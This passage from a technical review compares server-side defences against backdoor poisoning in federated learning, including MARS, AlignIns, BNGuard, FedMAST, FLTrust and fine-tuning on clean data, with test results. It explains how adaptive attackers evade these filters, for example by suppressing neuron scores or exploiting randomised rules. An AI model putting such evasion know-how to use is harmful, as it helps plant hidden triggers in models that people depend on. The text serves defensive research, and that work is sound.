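Molina-Coronado's own defence avoids much of this feedback. Honest clients look for possible triggers during training but repair the model only at the end, and they keep the triggers they found private so that attackers cannot target whatever the repair missed. Much of this advantage comes from waiting until after the last round, when attackers have no more updates to send. A server that cleaned the model once at that point would also give them nothing to adapt to, but it would have to find the backdoor without data. A keyboard model that keeps learning from its users has no last round, so neither kind of defence could wait for it.

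In Google's newer system for training Gboard models, phones upload data instead of training the model themselves. Any defence would run on Google's servers, but a malicious phone would have far fewer models to compare than if phones did the training. How much an attacker learns depends more on where the training happens than on where the defence runs.

### Adding noise

A server can add noise to the global model before sending it out. In the test with 128 film-review passages, Shrikanth and colleagues found that every level of noise they tried reduced the number of passages recovered from 100 to zero. Clipping left the number at 100, because it shrinks an update without changing the pattern of weights that reveals the text.

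Differential privacy can also hide the filter's decision, because the noise obscures each contribution, including the attacker's update. Suppose the noise in one round gives ε = 1, ignoring the small allowance δ. Accepting the attacker's update can then change the probability of any resulting model by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, if the server's other decisions stay the same. An attacker who starts with even odds can become at most 73% sure that the server accepted the update. After three such rounds with the same decision, the limit rises to 95%.

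However, this noise does not hide the average honest update. Differential privacy protects individuals, but the model still has to learn what clients have in common, so enough noise to hide the average would also stop the model from learning.

The noise harms training most in small federations. The server adds a fixed amount of noise to the sum of the updates and then divides by the number of clients, so the average contains a hundred times as much noise with 10 clients as with 1,000. Melis and colleagues tried to train a model with this protection and up to 30 participants, but training never converged, and they concluded that it would need thousands of participants. Naseri and colleagues later trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 10 clients per round, though it lost some accuracy. In small federations, one client's data are also easiest to pick out, and a malicious client is most likely to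 receive every global model.

### Delaying the model

The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues needs the global models from before and after a round, so a server could avoid sending both to the same client. In a large federation, a client rarely receives both anyway. The eight attackers in the word-prediction task have a phone taking part in only about one round in a hundred, so they would receive the models from two consecutive rounds only about once in 10,000 rounds.

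A federation of twelve hospitals would have to arrange for each hospital to miss some rounds, for example by splitting them into two groups of six that take turns. A single malicious hospital would then receive only every other global model, and the difference between two consecutive copies would combine one round of updates from each group. But each round would average updates from only half as many hospitals, and two malicious hospitals in different groups could together collect every model.

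The server could instead keep all the hospitals in every round and send them an older model. The hospitals would then compute updates for weights that the server had already changed, which would slow or destabilise training. The attackers would still get their feedback, but later.

### Keeping the rule secret or random

An attacker who doesn't know the server's rule has more trouble evading it. Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022) argue in *MixTailor* that attackers will eventually work out any fixed rule. Their server instead chooses a rule at random from a pool in each round, after the updates have arrived. The attacker may know every rule in the pool but cannot know which one the server will use.

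This makes feedback less useful to the attacker. Suppose there are four rules and a certain kind of malicious update gets past only one of them. If the server always used that rule, an attacker who discovered the weakness could get through in every round. If the server picks a rule at random each round, the same update gets through in one round out of four, and the result of one round does not help the attacker predict the next.

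Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues proved that training with their method converges under certain conditions, including on heterogeneous data. On handwritten digits, the method came within 2% of the accuracy of what they call an omniscient model. However, they designed it to counter attacks on overall performance and state that it is not meant to stop backdoors.

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor even if the server accepts its updates in only a quarter of the rounds. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, a malicious client that took part in every round needed 75 rounds to reach 50% success on rare digits. With a quarter of its updates accepted, it would need 300 rounds if progress were proportional to the number accepted. It could take longer, because honest clients would have more time to counteract the backdoor. Choosing a rule at random also doesn't stop an update that passes every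 rule in the pool, such as the malicious 1.05 among the seven clients, which both Multi-Krum and a length limit would accept.

### Hiding the model from the clients that use it

Protected hardware could let clients run the model without being able to read all of it. *Pelta* (2023) hides part of the calculation of gradients, which show how a small change to an input would affect the model's answer. An attacker without them has to rely more on trial and error. The paper reports that this protected image models against one gradient-based method of finding adversarial examples. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) applies the same idea by shielding some of the model's layers.

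Neither system addresses a client that plants a backdoor through its updates. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* assumes the attacker otherwise follows the protocol and excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. If some layers remain readable, clients can still compare those layers between rounds.

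*Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) uses the secure area built into many phone processors to protect gradients during training. It proposes this on the grounds that other privacy methods don't stop attacks by malicious clients, and that differential privacy also reduces accuracy. Hardware avoids that loss, but every client needs a suitable device, and the protection depends on how secure the hardware is.

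Even a completely hidden model would have to give answers to be useful on a phone. The phone's owner could show it a picture with the trigger to see whether the backdoor worked, and could still train it on mislabelled pictures.

### If the attacker knows everything

These remedies are meant to keep information from the attacker. Under the cryptographic principle that Bagdasaryan and colleagues follow, a system should have only one secret, a key that its owner can replace if it leaks. The random choice in MixTailor works somewhat like a key that the server replaces in every round. A secret threshold in a fixed filter is a poor key because each decision an attacker observes narrows the range of possible thresholds.

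If a defence works against attackers who know the average update and the rule, it doesn't matter that the global model reveals both. The length limit that Lycklama and colleagues tested partly meets this standard, because it stopped single-round attacks even when the attackers knew the limit. Differential privacy's guarantee also holds whatever the attacker knows, but it becomes weak when there are several attackers.

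Hiding information from attackers would also do little against some of the most persistent backdoors. A client that trains on mislabelled Southwest planes round after round, as in those tests, can send the update its data produce without knowing the average honest update or the server's last decision. Hiding that information is most useful for protecting filters that judge updates by resemblance.

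Designing a filter on the assumption that attackers know everything, including its rule, does not keep training data private. A hospital, for example, still has to protect its patients' records with noise, rounds that include more clients, or hardware that hides the model, even if the defence against backdoors needs none of these.

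## How well do server-only defences hold up in tests?

To test a server-side defence, researchers simulate a federation, have some clients run a published attack, and measure the attack success rate. Several defences from 2025 and 2026 do very well in these tests without any data on the server, and their results are the best evidence against Molina-Coronado's objections. The strength of that evidence depends on how many attackers the tests included and what those attackers knew about the defence.

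### Scoring neurons instead of updates

Wan and colleagues argue that earlier filters fail because the length, distance and direction of an update are only weakly related to whether it contains a backdoor. An attacker can make all three look ordinary and keep the backdoor. Their defence, MARS, instead checks each client's model for neurons that could react strongly to a trigger.

Ideally, the server would run a client's model on the same picture with and without the trigger and measure how much each neuron's output changed. Wan and colleagues call this change "backdoor energy". The server has no pictures and doesn't know the trigger, so MARS uses an upper limit that it can calculate from the weights alone. A neuron's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its inputs. For a neuron that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, the constant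 is the length of its list of weights. With weights of (3, 4) the constant is 5, so moving the inputs by a distance of 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.5. Applying this layer by layer gives

backdoor energy ≤ (neuron's own constant) × (constants of all earlier layers) × (average size of the trigger's change to the input)

Neurons in the same layer share the last two factors, so MARS drops these and scores each neuron by its own constant.

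The derivation has a gap because neurons share those factors only within one model, while MARS compares models from different clients, whose earlier layers may have different constants. A high upper limit also shows only that a neuron could react strongly to some change, which may not be a trigger. The case for MARS therefore depends on its experiments.

A backdoor usually involves few neurons, so the server keeps only the top 5% of scores in each layer. It then groups the clients into two clusters using Wasserstein distance, which for two lists of equal length is the average gap between their entries after both are sorted. Suppose two malicious models have scores of (1, 2, 6) and (6, 2, 1) because the backdoor uses different neurons in each, and an honest model has (1, 1, 1). By straight-line distance, each malicious model is closer to the honest one (5.1) than to the other malicious one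 (7.1). By Wasserstein distance, the malicious models are 0 apart, because their sorted lists are identical, and each is 2 from the honest one.

MARS then keeps only the cluster with the lower scores, whatever its size, so it doesn't need an honest majority. If the clusters are very close together, it treats every client as honest and keeps them all.

Wan and colleagues tested MARS on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Of the 100 clients, 20 were malicious, and each round included 20 clients, always with four attackers. The table gives the results for the hardest attack, 3DFed, from 2023, which uses feedback from the global model to adapt its later updates. DeepSight, an earlier filter, groups clients by their models' internal structure and outputs. FedCLP removes high-scoring neurons from every client's model, using much the same score as MARS.

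| Defence | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: honest clients rejected | CIFAR-100: attack success | CIFAR-100: honest clients rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Multi-Krum | 97.3% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| FoolsGold | 96.3% | 0.3% | 100% | 0% |
| FLAME | 97.5% | 55.6% | 1.0% | 31.3% |
| DeepSight | 98.9% | 6.3% | 10.6% | 25% |
| FedCLP | 7.6% | – | 1.0% | – |
| MARS | 9.9% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

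An attack success rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10, or 1% on CIFAR-100, means the backdoor isn't working. Wan and colleagues include test pictures that already belong to the attacker's target class, and even a clean model assigns about 10% of CIFAR-10 pictures, or 1% of CIFAR-100 pictures, to that class. FedCLP also stopped the backdoor, but it cut main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 69.3%, compared with 85.1% for MARS.

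Against the 3DFed attack on CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum rejected four updates per round, all from honest clients. Against an older attack that simply enlarges malicious updates, it had rejected exactly the four malicious ones. FLAME, tested against 3DFed, rejected more than half of the honest clients and accepted 97.5% of the malicious updates.

On CIFAR-100, however, FLAME rejected every malicious client, but also 31% of the honest ones. It also stopped 3DFed on CIFAR-10 when clients had similar data. FLAME can therefore work against an adaptive attack, but the server's operator would have trouble predicting when.

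MARS held up in a wide range of other tests. It still detected every attacker when 95% of clients were malicious. It also reduced the success rate from 80% to zero for a semantic backdoor that made the model label cars in front of striped walls as birds. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Wan and colleagues tested only the older enlarging attack because they could not get the newer ones to work.

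### Attackers who know about MARS

Wan and colleagues also tested MARS against attackers who knew the server used it and trained their models to keep backdoor energy low. Mild efforts made no difference. Stronger ones pushed the malicious clients' scores below the honest clients' scores, so MARS chose the wrong cluster, accepting every malicious client and rejecting between 97.5% and 99.4% of the honest ones.

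Attack success reached 100%, while main-task accuracy fell to 10%. A model that put every picture in the attacker's class would get the same results. Honest clients would quickly notice that such a model was useless, so the attack was closer to sabotage than to a hidden backdoor.

The remedy was to trust the larger cluster instead of the lower-scoring one, which brought attack success back to 9.3–9.9% but gave up the protection against a malicious majority. The server must choose between a rule that withstands any number of uninformed attackers and one that withstands informed attackers only while they are a minority.

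Both rules also need the malicious scores to differ from the honest ones. In every reported test with informed attackers, the clustering separated the two groups almost perfectly because their scores were far enough apart. If the scores overlapped, neither rule could tell the groups apart, and the tests don't show whether a backdoor could still work in that case.

The standard version of MARS saves time by skipping the fully connected layers, which come last in these image models. When attackers changed only those layers, MARS again accepted them all and rejected everyone else. The backdoor didn't work, though, apparently because those layers alone could not learn it without losing accuracy. When MARS checked every layer, it caught the attackers but rejected a quarter of the honest clients.

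### Checking directions more closely

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) compares updates, as older defences do, but in more detail. Its defence, AlignIns, calculates two numbers for each client. The first is the cosine similarity between the client's update and the current global model. For the second, the server finds whether most clients' updates raise or lower each weight, then takes the largest 30% of the entries in the client's update and calculates the share whose sign matches the majority. If the majority signs for three such entries are (+, −, −) and the client's are (+, +, −), the share is two thirds.

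AlignIns rejects a client if either number is more than one standard deviation above or below the median. It then clips the remaining updates to their median length.

Most tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. On CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data, three attacks succeeded between 42% and 86% of the time without a defence. AlignIns reduced their success rates to between 1.1% and 2.7%. It worked about as well with 100 clients when 20 took part in each round.

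Clipping was essential on heterogeneous data. In one test, the attack success rate was 47% when the defence checked both numbers without clipping, and 1.7% when it also clipped. The defence also needed its strict cut-off. When Xu and colleagues loosened it from one standard deviation to two, the success rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 57% for one attack and 81% for another.

Such a strict cut-off probably rejects many honest clients. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, 68% of clients would pass each check. If the checks were also independent, only 47% would pass both, so AlignIns would reject about half of the honest clients even without an attack. Main-task accuracy fell only slightly in the AlignIns paper's attack-free tests, from 85.1% to 83.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.3% to 59.2% on CIFAR-100. But benchmark clients hold much the same kinds of pictures, so rejecting half of them does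 little harm to accuracy.

AlignIns comes with a mathematical guarantee. If m of n clients are malicious, and m is less than about a third of n, then

squared distance from the honest average ≤ (1 + m/(n − 2m)) × C

where C grows with the differences between honest clients and with the clipping limit. For 20 clients, the factor in brackets is 1 with no attackers and 1.33 with four. Like Krum's guarantee, this one does not rule out a backdoor. Xu and colleagues note that the two are of the same order, yet one attack in their tests succeeded 95.6% of the time against Multi-Krum.

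AlignIns was also tested against two kinds of attacker who knew about it. One copied the signs of a randomly chosen honest update, and the other matched the majority sign on every weight. Neither had a success rate above 2.34%. The second was an easy test, because perfect agreement with the majority is unusual and AlignIns rejects clients that agree too much. Attackers who aimed for an ordinary level of agreement would have been a harder test.

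### Reading traces of the data

Xu, Zhang and Hu also designed a defence against one kind of backdoor. Their paper *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack whose trigger is an entire picture from outside the task, such as a handwritten digit shown to a model that classifies animals and vehicles. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious, the attack succeeded between 67% and almost 100% of the time against eight existing defences.

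Their defence against it, BNGuard, uses batch normalisation layers, which many image models contain. These layers rescale the numbers passing through them and keep a running record of their mean and variance. A client that trains on digits as well as CIFAR-10 pictures ends up with a different record. The server reads each client's record from the first such layer, condenses it to four numbers, sorts the clients into two clusters and keeps the larger cluster.

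BNGuard reduced attack success to between 6.7% and 8.7% on CIFAR-10 at three levels of heterogeneity, while FLAME left it above 99%. Across three settings, BNGuard accepted 1.5% of malicious updates when it used the first batch normalisation layer and 55% when it used the last.

BNGuard works because the model a client returns contains a rough summary of the client's data. BNGuard is therefore a partial exception to the rule that the server cannot inspect the data. But the summary has no information about labels. A photograph of a green car affects the summary in the same way whether the client labels it "car" or "bird", so BNGuard would probably miss many ordinary backdoors.

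Xu and colleagues tested the defence only against their own attack and its variants, and assumed that the attackers knew nothing about the defence. The algorithm always makes two clusters and discards the smaller one, so it would reject some honest clients in every round that had no attacker.

### Combining many signals

An attacker who hides one sign of a backdoor may make another more visible. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) bases its defence, FedMAST, on this idea. FedMAST takes 22 measurements of each update, including its length, its direction and how the changes are spread over the layers. It compares them with the other clients' measurements in that round and with a history of accepted updates.

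A further check looks at pairs of measurements together. If a and b are the number of standard deviations by which a client differs from the median on each (calculated in a way that limits the effect of outliers), the pair's score is

√(a² + b²)

With a limit of 3, a client that was 2.5 away on both measurements would pass each check separately but fail the combined check with a score of 3.5. FedMAST rejects a client that fails at least two of these three checks.

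It also tracks each client over time, using six more measurements of the structure of its updates. Random differences tend to cancel out over several rounds, but a small shift that always goes the same way remains, and is enough on its own to reject a client. If a round looks suspicious overall, the server uses the median change for each weight instead of the average.

The main tests ran for 200 rounds on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and 10 per round, between one and four of them malicious. FedMAST kept the success rates of six attacks between 0.9% and 2.6%. Its checks caught different attacks. Against an attack that closely matches honest updates layer by layer, tracking clients over time flagged 89% of malicious updates, while the other checks flagged less than 2%. Against 3DFed, tracking flagged none of the malicious updates and the other checks flagged all of them.

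Subramanian and colleagues also designed an attacker who knew how FedMAST worked but not its current thresholds or stored history. The attacker used models trained on their own data to estimate what honest updates looked like. FedMAST rejected all of the attacker's updates and kept attack success at about 1%, compared with 26% for FLAME and nearly 100% for Multi-Krum and AlignIns. The researchers leave two harder cases for future work, namely attackers who optimise directly against the long-term tracking and attackers who return under new identities.

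FedMAST also wrongly rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates. These rejections fell disproportionately on a few clients. Five groups of client data made up 6.5% of honest appearances but a third of the wrongful rejections, and FedMAST rejected them 69% of the time. In the one attack that Subramanian and colleagues examined more closely, the most affected clients had a fairly typical mix of labels, so the label mix doesn't explain why FedMAST kept rejecting them.

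FedMAST also had the advantage of starting the main tests with a stored history of 50 rounds without attackers. In one test without this history, against an attack that enlarges its updates, it accepted malicious updates in the first two rounds and then rejected all 98 that followed. Against the attack that matches honest updates, removing the history reduced the share of malicious updates caught from 99.7% to 67.5%.

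### A benchmark of older defences

In the BackFed benchmark, Dao and colleagues compared defences under the same conditions. They made 10% of clients malicious, chose clients at random in each round and gave the server no clean data. The attackers did not know the server's rule. The attacks began after normal training had finished and lasted 300 rounds. The benchmark does not include MARS, AlignIns, BNGuard or FedMAST, but it shows that older defences perform unevenly.

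The table gives average attack success on CIFAR-10 over the last 30 rounds of the attack. RLR (robust learning rate) reverses the change to a weight if too few clients agree on its direction. The IBA attack optimises its trigger against the global model.

| Defence | Fixed pattern | Rare images | Optimised trigger (IBA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 46.6% | 100% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 100% |
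| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 35.4% | 100% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 46.8% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 58.0% | 100% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 14.5% | 100% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 2.8% | 60.8% |

Some defences left the model worse off than no defence. Only 4% of the updates that FLAME rejected in the fixed-pattern test were malicious. Rejecting honest clients gives the remaining attackers more influence. If one client in ten is malicious and the server drops four honest ones, the attacker's share of the average rises from 10% to 17%.

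RLR did best on CIFAR-10, but on a dataset of handwritten characters, even with no attack, it reduced accuracy to 28%, compared with 75% for plain averaging. The ranking of the filters also changed with the dataset. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum caught 83% of malicious updates in the fixed-pattern attack and FLAME caught 12%, but on the handwriting data Multi-Krum caught 26% and FLAME caught 69%. Dao and colleagues also gave Multi-Krum the number of attackers in each round, which a real server would not know.

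They attribute the success of IBA to a breakdown in detection, but their results don't support this. Multi-Krum caught 82% of malicious updates in the IBA test, almost as many as in the fixed-pattern test, and the attack still succeeded every time. A better explanation is that optimised triggers can fool even a clean model, as the benchmark's measurements before any poisoning showed. A filter that removed every malicious update would not fix that. (Three of the benchmark's four authors, Nguyen, Doan and Wong, also co-wrote the paper that introduced IBA.)

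### Why success against known attacks may not last

The designers of a published attack usually could not have planned for a defence that came later, but a real attacker can choose or adapt an attack after learning about the defence. If a defence holds five attacks to a 1% success rate but a sixth succeeds 96% of the time, the average success rate is about 17%. An attacker who knows which attack works can expect 96%.

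Some defences have failed in later tests. In BackdoorIndicator, from 2024, the server uses unrelated images to plant its own task in the global model, then checks how each client's training affects that task. In tests by Wan and colleagues, it worked well against the enlarging attack but caught none of the clients using 3DFed. In its own paper, AlignIns limited the success rate of an attack that splits its trigger among several clients to about 2% or less on CIFAR-10, but in the FedMAST tests the same type of attack succeeded 90% of the time. AlignIns also rejected between 52% and 65% of honest updates in those tests, in line with the estimate of about half based on its cut-off.

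Reports of these later failures call for some caution because the people who made them were promoting a rival defence. Subramanian and colleagues say they kept the number of attackers within the limits each defence assumes. But in the split-trigger test, four of the ten clients in each round were malicious, and the guarantee for AlignIns holds only when fewer than a third are. In the tests with 3DFed and the attack that matches honest updates, three clients in ten were malicious, just within that limit, and AlignIns still failed almost completely.

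Coding errors can also distort comparisons. Dao and colleagues found that the published code for 3DFed contained a faulty version of DeepSight that was much worse at detecting malicious updates. If the MARS tests reused it, DeepSight's results there are worse than they should be. Dao and colleagues also corrected a fault in how another published attack handled images, which made that attack much less effective.

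Tests with informed attackers are more useful, but only as good as the attackers the researchers devise. The table compares the four newer defences on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Malicious clients per round | Success of known attacks | Success of informed attackers | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 20% | 9.4–10.0% | 100%; 9.3–9.9% with the majority rule | 0% |
| AlignIns | 20% | 1.1–2.7% | 1.8–2.3% | 52–65% in the FedMAST tests |
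| BNGuard | 20% | 6.7–8.7% | Not tested | 0–1.1% |
| FedMAST | 10–40% | 0.9–2.6% | 1.0% | 4–24% |

The attack success rates reported for different defences are not directly comparable. Subramanian and colleagues leave out test pictures that already belong to the attacker's target class, while Wan and colleagues include them, so 1% for FedMAST and 10% for MARS can both mean that the backdoor failed.

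MARS is the only one of these defences whose designers found an attacker that defeated the original version. Its test is more informative because the attackers were strong enough to expose a weakness. If a defence passes every test its designers try, it may be very strong, or the designers may not have found the right attack yet.

### How many malicious clients are realistic?

These tests may also exaggerate the danger. Researchers commonly make 20% to 40% of clients malicious, which would be extraordinary in a large phone network. In a network of 100 million phones, 20% would be 20 million compromised phones. Even the 10% in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues would mean about 66,000 malicious users in its task based on posts from 660,000 Twitter accounts. Lycklama and colleagues relied on the same point when they judged the remaining risk small in large deployments.

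Tests also often guarantee that several attackers take part in the same round. If one phone in a thousand were malicious and the server picked 100 at random for each round, about 90% of rounds would have no attacker, and fewer than one in 250,000 would have four or more.

Some attacks depend on coordination between malicious clients. The designers of the split-trigger attack assumed that all the attackers would take part together, but Dao and colleagues found that the attack was much weaker when the server picked clients at random. With random selection and no defence, it averaged 38% success on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on the handwriting data. They also note that attacks with optimised triggers require malicious clients to keep exchanging the latest trigger, which takes time and communication.

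This objection is strong for phones. A small share of attackers can still do harm, as the word-prediction attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed, but that attack relied on greatly enlarged updates. A limit on update length restricts such updates, and attacks that stay within the limit need many rounds.

The objection is much weaker for small federations. One malicious hospital out of twelve is about 8% of the clients, and three are 25%. Compromising three hospitals might be hard, but it is far more plausible than taking over 20 million phones.

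If attackers are rare, how a filter treats honest clients when there is no attack also matters more. Dao and colleagues found that in rounds without attackers on the handwriting data, FLAME rejected 39% of clients, DeepSight 26% and BackdoorIndicator 99%. In an attack-free test on CIFAR-10, MARS rejected no clients with its standard setting and 43% with a stricter one.

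## How much does a small clean dataset on the server help?

Many of the server's difficulties come from having no trusted data. Several defences therefore give it clean reference data, a small set of examples that it collects itself or gets from a trusted source. The server still cannot inspect clients' data, but it can compare their updates with one computed from the clean data, or train the global model further on that data.

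### Comparing updates with a trusted one

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, proposed the best-known defence of this kind. In every round, the server trains the current global model on its clean examples, just as a client would, and gets its own update, Δ₀. It then scores each client's update Δ:

trust score = max(0, cosine similarity of Δ and Δ₀)

The server ignores updates that score 0, rescales the others to the length of Δ₀, and averages them using the trust scores as weights.

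Suppose the clean examples in the two-weight example give an update of (+0.1, +0.1). The first client's update of (+0.3, −0.1) then scores 0.45, the second's (+0.1, +0.2) scores 0.95, and the third's (−0.1, +0.2) scores 0.32. All three contribute, and the combined update is (+0.06, +0.08). But if the clean examples resembled the first client's data and gave (+0.3, −0.1), the scores would be 1, 0.14 and 0, and the third client would have no influence.

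Most of the tests used 100 clean examples and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, an attack that greatly enlarged the malicious updates succeeded 100% of the time against plain averaging, 96% against the trimmed mean, 7% against Krum and 2% against FLTrust. However, the model trained with Krum misclassified 44% of ordinary images, compared with 18% for FLTrust. Across six datasets, the attack succeeded at most 3% of the time against FLTrust. On handwritten digits, its success rate stayed near zero even when 95% of clients were malicious, because FLTrust compares clients' updates with the server's own update and doesn't rely on a majority of clients being honest.

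Clean data can also avoid the lower bound that Karimireddy and colleagues proved. In their ten-client example, the server could not tell whether the one client that reported 10 instead of 0 had real data. Suppose the server had 100 examples drawn at random from all the honest clients' data. If that client were honest, about ten of these examples would fit a value of 10, and the chance that none did would be below 0.01%. The server could then tell whether the client's data was real.

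A small clean dataset helps less with rare data. If one honest client in 1,000 had unusual data, a random sample of 100 examples would include none of that data about 90% of the time, and even a sample of 2,000 would include none 14% of the time.

Cao and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for any number of malicious clients, but it is weak. It assumes that all clients' data and the clean examples come from the same distribution, and that the error function has a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks lack. In each round, it limits the error of the combined gradient to

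3 × (error of the server's own gradient) + 2 × (length of the true gradient)

A server that used only its own gradient would do better than this limit, so the evidence for including clients comes from the experiments. A server that trained alone on 100 clean digits misclassified 21% of test images, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

### Why a trusted update may miss a backdoor

The enlarging attack was the only backdoor attack in these tests, and rescaling removes the advantage it depends on. Cao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the rule and every client's update, but those attackers aimed to reduce overall accuracy.

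The clean examples show the server how to improve the model on ordinary inputs, but they do not contain the trigger, so they provide no direct evidence about how the model behaves when the trigger is present. Suppose one weight matters only for the main task and another only for the backdoor. The server's own update is (1, 0), and a malicious client sends (1, 0.5). The malicious update's trust score is 0.89, which is very high given that honest updates can be almost at right angles to each other.

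*TrojanDam* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested FLTrust against an attack that lasted 600 rounds, with one malicious client among the ten in every round. The attack concentrated the backdoor in weights that honest clients seldom change, and used a trigger blended faintly into the whole image. It succeeded 76.2% of the time against FLTrust and 79.5% when the server only clipped updates. These figures may depend on how suitable FLTrust's clean data were, and the paper promotes a rival defence. But one would expect FLTrust to help little here, because its score measures only agreement on ordinary inputs.

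### Fine-tuning the global model

A server with clean examples can also fine-tune the global model, that is, train it a little further on them. *Hammer and Anvil* presents a theory of when this works, based on the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

δ = ‖expected honest update − expected malicious update‖

When malicious updates change the weights a lot (large δ), a filter can detect them or a robust aggregation rule limits their influence. When the change is small, fine-tuning can undo it without harming the rest of the model.

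Either kind of defence leaves the attacker an opening when used alone, and a combination may leave one too. Suppose a filter stops every attack with a δ above 5 and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with a δ below 3. An attacker who chooses a δ of 4 can get past both. If better fine-tuning removed every backdoor with a δ below 6, the gap would close. The paper conjectures that some pair of defences closes it.

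In tests of this idea, the attacker knew the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest update in the round before sending any malicious ones. No client in a normal federation knows this much. A defence that withstands such an attacker should also withstand less informed ones using similar methods, but a defence that fails may still work against a realistic attacker.

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, up to eight of them malicious. The server had 2,000 clean images, which was 4% of the training data and slightly less than the average client held. The researchers counted a defence as broken once attack success reached 50%.

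The table shows how many malicious clients it took to break each defence, with and without fine-tuning. Median-of-means averages the updates in random groups, then takes the median of those averages for each weight. Multi-Metrics scores updates by two kinds of distance and by direction, and keeps the best 30%. The last two columns give results with the number of malicious clients that broke the combination of defence and fine-tuning, or with eight if nothing broke it.

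| Defence | Malicious clients needed: alone | With fine-tuning | Attack success with fine-tuning | Main-task accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1 | 1 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |

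Every defence failed when used alone, and a single malicious client was enough to defeat fine-tuning. FLAME failed only narrowly against two malicious clients, with an attack success rate of 55.6%, but the rate reached 98.3% with eight. Adding fine-tuning to Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics kept the rate below 50% even when 40% of clients were malicious.

The fine-tuning method raises and lowers the learning rate on a fixed schedule. In its original form it often made training unstable, so the researchers limited the size of each gradient. The server also has to decide when to stop without being able to measure attack success. In these tests it could keep the version with the highest main-task accuracy, which was also the most accurate version with attack success below 50%.

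The three successful combinations also worked when clients had heterogeneous data. With eight malicious clients, the attack succeeded 12.6% of the time against FLAME with fine-tuning, 19.9% against Krum and 37.9% against Multi-Metrics. Main-task accuracy was 70.1%, 73.3% and 74.3% respectively. On handwritten digits, the attack success rates were 21.8%, 11.7% and 37.1% in the same order, and accuracy stayed above 97%.

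Krum alone failed against one malicious client, but it withstood eight once the server added fine-tuning on clean data. This is strong evidence that clean data can make a server-side defence much harder to beat.

### How much protection is left to explain

A backdoor that works a third of the time is still dangerous. If an attacker could try three images, each with an independent 35.5% chance of working, at least one would work 73% of the time. The remaining success rate also seems too high to be chance. In 11 of 12 tests with older attacks that did not adapt to the defence, the same three combinations held attack success to about 3–4%, which is probably close to the rate for a model without a working backdoor.

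Accuracy also fell, to 74.9% for FLAME with fine-tuning, compared with 84.6% for an undefended model with the same number of malicious clients (eight). FLAME alone reached 80.1%, so it accounted for almost half of that loss. But adding fine-tuning to Multi-Metrics raised accuracy from 78.6% to 79.6%.

The attacker may also have been less well adapted than the description suggests. The researchers designed their attacks against single defences, and argue that the best attack on a filter is also the best attack on that filter with fine-tuning. This follows only if δ alone determines how well an attack works. Two malicious updates can be equally far from the honest average, but one may leave a backdoor that survives fine-tuning better. A stronger test would use an attacker who looks for updates whose backdoors survive fine-tuning.

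One of the paper's results also conflicts with its theory. According to the theory, every filter or robust aggregation rule removes the backdoor once δ is large enough, but the successful attack on median-of-means used updates far larger than any honest one. Clipping and median-of-means limit the effect of such an update without rejecting it, so some of its influence can remain in every round. Krum, FLAME and Multi-Metrics can discard it. This may be why fine-tuning closed the gap only for those three.

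*Hammer and Anvil* describes attacks on 13 defences and reports that four or fewer malicious clients are enough to break them, but the researchers ran only seven of the attacks. They did not test the attacks on four recent defences: MARS, AlignIns, BART-FL and MASA. MASA also uses clean data. The server makes each client's model unlearn the main task and looks for models that respond unusually. The attack designed for MARS would try to make malicious and honest scores overlap, the case that the tests of MARS left open. The researchers expect all four attacks to work because they follow the same principles as the successful ones, which is plausible but untested.

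All the experiments used images, and the clean examples came from the same collection as the clients' data. A random sample of 2,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images would contain no Southwest planes. Fine-tuning on it would not directly train the model to stop labelling those planes as trucks, and could also weaken what the model had learned about them from honest clients.

The successful combinations rely on filters, so they would not work with secure aggregation unless the server could run those filters on encrypted updates. Fine-tuning needs only the global model, and clients can prove that their updates are within a length limit without revealing them. Norm clipping with fine-tuning would therefore be the easiest combination to use with secure aggregation, but it failed when four of the 20 clients were malicious.

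### Planting a test with unrelated images

Some servers can't get examples of the clients' task but can easily get other images, such as handwritten characters when the clients are training on photographs. BackdoorIndicator uses these other images to plant its test in the global model. The method builds on the paper's finding that when two backdoors lead to the same class, training the second helps preserve the first.

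Before each round, the server trains the global model to give random labels to some unrelated images. Ordinary training tends to make the model forget those labels, while training a backdoor tends to preserve the ones that match the attacker's target class. When a client returns its model, the server checks what share of the planted labels in each class the model still gives. If the share for any class is above a threshold, such as 95%, the server rejects the client and takes that class to be the attacker's target.

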